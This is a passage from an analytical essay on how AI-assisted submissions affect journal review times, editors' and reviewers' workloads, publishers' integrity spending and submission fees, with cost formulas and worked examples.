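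Gorelick, the editor-in-chief, takes the steady acceptance rate of 33% to 35% as proof that reviewing is still rigorous. This is weak evidence, because reviewers could miss more errors and still reject the same share of papers. But the change in speed is too large to be chance. People can evidently review a paper within about a week when they have agreed in advance and have a reason to start promptly, so most of the usual wait is not spent reading the paper or writing the review.

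### Waiting times before and after ChatGPT

Publishing was getting faster in the decade before LLMs. Journalology's *Speed and workloads* reports that the average time from submission to publication fell from 199 days in 2011/12 to 163 in 2019/20. Much of the fall was due to two fast publishers, MDPI and the American Chemical Society. An industry average can improve because fast publishers grow, even if authors at other journals wait just as long.

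The more recent records point in different directions.

| Journal | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLOS ONE | Submission to acceptance | 157 days (2020) | 221 days (January 2023), then about 180 (from late 2023) |
| Frontiers in Oncology | Submission to acceptance | 77 days (July 2022) | 103 days (July 2023), then nearly 120 (late 2024) |
| Journal of the Medical Library Association | Time within which 80% of accepted papers were accepted | 346 days (2022) | 234 days (2024) |
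| Cyberpsychology | Median time to first decision with reviews | 153 days (2024) | 117 days (2025) |

The two largest journals became slower, but the timing makes AI an unlikely main cause. In *Reading the Leaves of Publishing Speed*, Petrou used PubMed dates to trace PLOS ONE's slowdown, which began in 2021. The time to acceptance had passed 200 days by mid-2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Petrou thinks a surge of submissions early in the pandemic overwhelmed the journal. When peer review sped up again, the delay moved to production, where the wait between acceptance and publication grew from 26 days in 2020 to over 60 in early 2025.

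The slowdown at Frontiers in Oncology is harder to interpret because it coincided with both ChatGPT's release and the mass retractions at Hindawi. Petrou thinks Frontiers may have added checks in response to the retractions, since paper mills often target cancer research. The journal also published 52% fewer papers in 2024 than in 2022, which is consistent with stricter screening. But PubMed has no record of rejected papers, so it can't show whether a rise in weak submissions also contributed.

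Checks that slow a journal may be worth the delay. At Hindawi, where paper mills were exploiting special issues, papers in those issues took an average of 67 days to be accepted in 2022, compared with 123 days for regular papers. The unusual speed was a warning sign that the publisher missed. Petrou says that publishers have since added integrity checks, often haphazardly, and that these typically slow manuscripts down. AI is partly responsible for the checks aimed at fabricated references, but paper mills were operating before LLMs, so publishers would have needed other checks anyway.

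The improvements are also hard to credit to AI. *Operational developments at the Journal of the Medical Library Association* reports that the journal's editors had taken over a publishing schedule that was behind. Cyberpsychology's reviewed papers were processed faster in a year when its editors, who do not mention any AI tool, needed to send fewer reviewer invitations.

Even ScholarOne's figures are difficult to reconcile. Saver reports that the median time from submission to acceptance rose by 23 days between 2018 and 2025. But Silverchair's 2025 report, covering the years to 2024, found that publication times fell by 6 to 19 days in five broad fields, and that time to acceptance had its largest one-year drop in 2024. Either acceptance took much longer in 2025 or the two reports measured different things. If Silverchair grouped papers by submission year, it would also have underestimated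 the time to acceptance for 2024, because the slowest papers would not yet have been accepted.

A sharp slowdown in 2025 would fit the growth in submissions, but greater difficulty finding reviewers could also add about 23 days. Any effect of the 33% jump in submissions in early 2026 will mostly appear in next year's figures, because many of those papers are only now reaching a final decision.

### Journals that run out of capacity

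Some editors have temporarily stopped accepting submissions to deal with the papers they already have. A journal at the University of Granada closed to submissions from October 2025 until April because its editors had received more papers than they could evaluate without excessive delays (*New Submissions Closed*, 2025). In January 2026, Peter Wilkie, who edits a botany journal, blamed an "unprecedented level of submissions" for its suspension and gave no reopening date (*New submissions to the Journal are temporarily suspended*, 2026). The Indonesian Journal of Applied Linguistics announced a two-month closure from April (*Manuscript Processing and Submission Closing*, 2026).

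None of these editors mention AI. Editors at the development-economics journals, where submissions rose by 34% in a year, told the World Bank's David McKenzie that they were not seeing many papers that AI alone appeared to have written. They had noticed more authors using it to improve their English. McKenzie thinks the 2025 figures are too early to reflect AI agents that can write a whole economics paper.

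In late 2026 a journal returned a survey of software practices in bioinformatics without reviewing it. The editors told Stephen Turner, a computational biologist, and his colleagues that submissions had increased dramatically and that "our current reviewing capacity has not been able to keep pace". *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the letter but does not name the journal.

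This probably counts as a quick first decision in the journal's statistics. Turner's group has to start again elsewhere, and the next journal's figures will not include the lost time either. Delay also goes uncounted when a journal is closed to submissions, because the clock cannot start until an author can submit. Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for one journal in the previous six months and was turning down more review requests than ever.

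## What publishing costs, and who pays

Turner's 13 reviews would have taken about two working weeks at six hours each. Volunteer reviewers like Turner share the work and expense of publishing with publishers, authors and their funders, and readers, who have to search a growing literature for the papers they need. AI increases some of these burdens and reduces others, so Thorp's claim that it makes publishing more expensive can be true for one group and false for another.

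### The cost of each accepted paper

A journal has to handle every submission, so each paper it accepts also carries the cost of the ones it rejects:

cost per accepted paper = (s + q × r) ÷ a

Here s is the cost of screening one submission, q is the share of submissions that go to reviewers, r is the cost of reviewing one paper, and a is the share of submissions the journal accepts. Both costs can be measured in money or in hours.

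Desk rejections per accepted paper rose from 1.69 in 2022 to 2.49 in 2025, according to Dahl's figures for ScholarOne. If each takes 30 minutes, which is only an assumption, the time editors spent on this screening rose from 51 to 75 minutes per accepted paper.

An extra 24 minutes is small compared with the time reviewers spend. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, sends half to review and accepts 200. Screening takes 30 minutes a paper, and two reviewers spend six hours each on every paper sent to review. The table shows what happens when the journal receives 500 more papers, all too weak to accept.

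| | Papers reviewed | Papers accepted | Hours per accepted paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 submissions | 500 | 200 | 32.5 |
| 500 more, all desk-rejected | 500 | 200 | 33.8 |
| 500 more, half sent to review | 750 | 200 | 48.8 |

The cost per accepted paper rises by 4% if editors can recognise the weak papers and by 50% if they can't. The cost of AI-assisted submissions therefore depends less on their number than on how quickly editors can judge them, and polished AI writing makes quick judgement harder.

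In an essay for The Scholarly Kitchen, DataSeer founder Tim Vines estimates the publisher's share of the cost of peer review. He assumes that a desk rejection costs $20, a rejection after review $100, and an acceptance $250 before production costs. With 15 million submissions a year and 30% accepted, peer review would cost publishers about $1.5 billion a year, or roughly $350 per published paper. Another five million weak submissions would add $100 million if editors desk-rejected them all.

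Weak papers that fail at the first screen cost publishers an estimated $22 for each of the 4.5 million papers published in a year. Vines, of DataSeer, which sells software that checks papers before submission, considers this a huge waste. The dollar values are guesses, and Vines suspects they are too low. If they are roughly right, these weak papers add only about 6% to what publishers spend on peer review.

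### Editors' and reviewers' time

Organization Science has had to recruit many more editors, all of whom are volunteers. Gartenberg and colleagues report that deputy editors, who decide which papers go further, rose in number from 6 to 11, and active senior editors, who handle the papers that pass, from about 30 to 60.

The journal's submissions grew by 42%, but its number of editors grew faster, so AI may not explain all the growth in editors. Each deputy editor's workload has stayed about the same, and each senior editor's has fallen. Some deputy editors still handle over 250 manuscripts a year. At 30 minutes each, that takes over 125 hours, or about three working weeks, and they spend much of that time on papers they reject.

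Springer Nature received 3.1 million submissions in 2025, and according to its *Research Integrity* page, over 180,000 external academic editors carry out initial evaluations alongside its own staff. If each submission takes 30 minutes to evaluate at this stage, the work takes 1.55 million hours a year, equivalent to about 880 people working full time. The publisher probably pays little or nothing for most of this time, although some external editors receive a fee and its own employees do part of the work.

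Reviewers' unpaid time has attracted more study. *Unpaid peer review is worth £1.9bn* (Corbyn, 2008) reported an estimate that this time was worth £1.9 billion a year worldwide. A later study, *A billion-dollar donation*, valued reviewers' time in three countries in 2020. It averaged the salaries of postdoctoral researchers and professors to get an hourly wage, $69.25 in the United States, and assumed about six hours per review. This makes an American review worth about $415, and the country's 3.6 million reviews worth $1.5 billion. The totals for China and the UK were $627 million and $391 million.

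Two American reviewers therefore give a paper about $830 worth of time, several times what Vines assumes the publisher spends on it. Reviewers don't bill for this time, so their universities bear the cost if they review during office hours, and they bear it themselves if they review in the evening.

Both estimates predate ChatGPT. The total may not have risen much since, because the pool of reviewers has grown but the average reviewer agrees to about a third fewer reviews than in 2018. But editors have more unpaid work, because they screen more papers and send more invitations. AI could reduce the reviewers' share. If an LLM cuts a six-hour review to four hours, it saves about $140 of an American reviewer's time. An AI review costs less than a dollar to produce, but AAAI added its AI reviews to the human ones, so they didn't reduce the $415.

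### What publishers spend and earn

Publishers now employ far more people to look for fraud and errors. According to STM's January 2026 report on integrity work, most specialist teams started with two or three people, and some larger publishers now have more than 100. Springer Nature's research integrity director, Chris Graf, has a team of 55, about three times its earlier size, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit*. Research Information's *Springer Nature reports growth in submissions, usage and OA publishing* gives an integrity headcount of 75, possibly because it includes staff the company has added in related teams such as technology and legal.

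These teams are small for the number of papers they protect. If each of the 75 people costs $100,000 a year, the total is $7.5 million, or about $14 for each of the 539,000 articles that Springer Nature published in 2025. AI is not the only reason publishers hired them. One team in STM's report dates from 2016, long before ChatGPT, and paper mills prompted much of the later expansion.

Spending on technology is harder to estimate. Elsevier says in *Investing in integrity* that it is investing "tens of millions of dollars" in tools that can check up to 7,500 manuscripts an hour. It doesn't say how many years this covers, so readers can't calculate a cost per paper.

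Running the software can be cheap. Gartenberg and colleagues estimated that running an AI-text detector on nearly 20,000 full manuscripts and reviews would cost $10,000, or about 50 cents each. People's time costs more. Research Information's *Research integrity solutions need to scale both ways* reports that panellists at a 2025 editors' conference advised small publishers to consider the hours they would spend assessing flagged papers as well as the price of a tool. More than half of the respondents to a survey in the same article named tight budgets and too few staff as problems with their publishing technology.

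Screening may also be leading publishers to stop a smaller share of the papers checked. In June 2026, STM's Integrity Hub was screening 200,000 papers a month, up from 125,000 the previous September, but publishers were still stopping about 1,000 a month on suspicion of paper-mill activity, or one in 200 instead of one in 125. The 1,000 is a round figure that STM may not have updated, and the newer papers may come from publishers with fewer problems.

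Screening can save money later, because investigating a published paper takes from weeks to years. Springer Nature retracted 1,462 articles in 2025, half as many as in 2024. Better screening may have helped, but the 2024 total included 1,797 articles published before 2023, so a cleared backlog could explain much of the fall.

STM's chief executive, Caroline Sutton, wrote in an April letter to a committee of the US Congress that integrity work creates "real and rising costs" (Sutton, 2026). She also argued that publishing has become better value. Over about a decade, the number of published papers rose by nearly 60% while journal revenue, not adjusted for inflation, rose by 18%, so revenue per paper fell by about a quarter. STM represents publishers and was arguing their case. The revenue figures end in 2024, so most of this fall happened before LLMs could have caused it.

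In the first half of 2026, underlying revenue in Springer Nature's research division rose by 7.2% and underlying profit by 8.2%, so its costs must have risen by about 7% (*Strong H1 performance led by momentum in Research. 2026 outlook updated*, 2026). The company published about 13% more articles, so its cost per article fell by roughly 5%. This is a rough estimate because the division also sells books and services.

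Wiley's chief executive, Matthew Kissner, told investors in the *Q4 2026 John Wiley & Sons Inc Earnings Call* that submissions grew 25% in the last financial year, published output 11% and research revenue 4%. Wiley's adjusted operating margin reached a record 17.7%, which Kissner credited to lower corporate expenses and better margins in research.

AI may have contributed to these savings, but neither company says how much. Springer Nature credits "operating leverage", which means spreading fixed costs over more sales, and unspecified efficiency measures. Its publishing platform provided AI help and checks for more than 1.5 million papers in 2025, according to the trade magazine InPublishing. An expert quoted in Palmer's *Publishers Embrace AI as Research Integrity Tool* (2025) sees an "obvious financial benefit" for publishers in faster production. Wiley also earns money from AI directly,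 partly by licensing its content. Its AI revenue was $49 million last year, up from $40 million.

Thorp's experience at Science is therefore not typical of the industry. Unlike Science, a large publisher can leave most of the first reading to academics, so its cost per article can fall even as the people who assess the papers do more work.

### Fees for publishing and submitting

If AI made publishing much more expensive, article processing charges might rise, but no published study shows that AI has raised them. What authors pay can also change for reasons other than AI, such as a new business model, as happened at the journal Statistics and Computing in July 2026. Eighteen associate editors announced their resignation after Springer Nature decided to make the journal fully open access, according to Retraction Watch's *‘The exploitation still remains’*. Authors could previously choose whether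 to pay for open access, but now all of them will have to pay $2,990, the same amount as before.

Vines expects publishers to pass on the cost of weak submissions through higher fees or subscriptions. If they passed on the whole $22 per paper, a charge of $2,990 would rise by less than 1%, which would be almost impossible to distinguish from inflation.

A submission fee, which authors pay even if the journal rejects the paper, would address the growth in submissions more directly. Fourie's *The Price of Submission* checked 500 economics journals in July 2026 and found that 113 (22.6%) charged one. The median fee was $143. Of the top 50 journals, 68% charged a fee, compared with 2% of the bottom 50.

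Fourie could match 66 of the journals with a list from 2019. Since then, 23 had raised their fees, one had lowered its fee and five had left theirs unchanged. Inflation probably accounts for part of the rises. Only one journal had introduced a fee, while two had dropped theirs, so economics journals have not yet started charging in response to AI.

Submission fees do not bring in enough to pay reviewers properly. If a journal sends half its submissions to two reviewers each, it needs an average of one report per submission. A $143 fee would then provide $143 per report, about a third of the value of the six hours an American reviewer spends on it. Biology Open, which pays £220 per report and gets reviews back much faster, would need a fee of about twice $143 to cover its payments.

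IJCAI, a large AI conference, introduced a submission fee for 2026 as the number of papers grew. In *The Price of Peer Review*, Zachariah (2025) objects that the fee charges for submissions without changing the incentives that make researchers submit so much. Zachariah valued reviewers' comments as a student and worries that fees will keep other students from learning this way.

### When an author's saving becomes an editor's cost

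The most obvious savings from AI have gone to authors. Gartenberg and colleagues say that a paper can now take days to write instead of weeks or months. Researchers who used to pay someone to correct their English can now use an LLM for much of that work. At the American wage of $69.25 an hour, an author who saves 20 hours on a paper saves nearly $1,400 of working time, considerably more than the value of the time two reviewers spend on it. If the author would have written the paper anyway, this saving lowers the cost of science.

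The calculation changes when the author uses the saved time to write another paper. Suppose a publication is worth 500 hours of work to an author, and writing up some weak results takes 100 hours. Writing the paper is worthwhile only if its chance of acceptance is above 20%. If an LLM cuts the writing to 20 hours, that threshold falls to 4%, and authors will submit papers they would not have written before. An editor who receives papers with a 4% chance of acceptance has to read 25 of them on average to find one to publish, which takes 12.5 hours at 30 minutes each.

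The author in this example is behaving sensibly. Most journals charge nothing for a submission, so the author does not take the editor's time into account.

Rejected papers multiply the cost, because authors send them elsewhere. If a share r of rejected authors try another journal each time, and nobody tries more than five, the average number of submissions per rejected paper is

1 + r + r² + r³ + r⁴

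Fourie calculates that this gives 1.94 submissions if half the authors continue and five if all do. An LLM can also reformat the paper and rewrite its cover letter for the next journal, which probably raises r.

This limits what one journal can achieve with a fee. If the fee sends an author to a free journal, another editor does the work. A fee reduces the total work only if authors give up, try fewer journals or choose journals that use fewer reviewers. Fourie also treats waiting as a deterrent, since a journal that takes a year to decide discourages authors even if it charges nothing. Faster decisions would save authors time, but they would also weaken this deterrent and send rejected papers to the next journal sooner.

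Gartenberg and colleagues suggest a fee that increases for authors who have several papers under review at once. Most authors would pay little, and the cost would fall mainly on those who submit in bulk. They recognise that the fee could also penalise authors who have little money or many good papers. Fourie found that 88 journals offer waivers to authors in low-income countries, so some journals already have a way to protect some of the authors with little money.

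Vines proposes that journals ask authors for work instead of money, for example by requiring them to share their data before they submit. Elaborate formatting rules once accidentally deterred weak submissions, because they made it tedious to send a paper to one journal after another. Sharing data is more useful than reformatting references. But one publishing professional who replied to Vines fears that extra steps would deter good authors too, and an LLM could do some of the steps for weak ones.

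### Readers, and what nobody counts

Publishers put out 6.3 million articles, reviews and conference papers in 2025, up 43% from 4.4 million in 2020, according to STM. AI is only one of several causes, but the growth adds to readers' work whatever the cause. In a speciality that produced 200 papers in 2020 and grew at the same rate, someone who skims every new paper would now have about 286 to get through. At ten minutes each, the extra papers take about 14 hours a year, more than it takes to review two papers. Readers gain if the additional papers are good, and an LLM can help them search and summarise. If the papers are formulaic or cite work that doesn't exist, readers also lose time checking them.

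Nobody has added up the costs to all four groups. Company accounts combine the cost of peer review with the costs of marketing, books and everything else, and leave out unpaid work. Publishers announce how many papers their AI tools have processed, but not how many staff hours the tools save or how many hours people spend on the papers the tools flag.

Even the basic numbers in the cost formula are hard to find. Fourie looked at the top 200 publications in the economics ranking and found usable editors' reports for 53. Of these, 35 gave the number of submissions, 20 gave the desk-rejection rate and two gave the total number of reviewers' reports.
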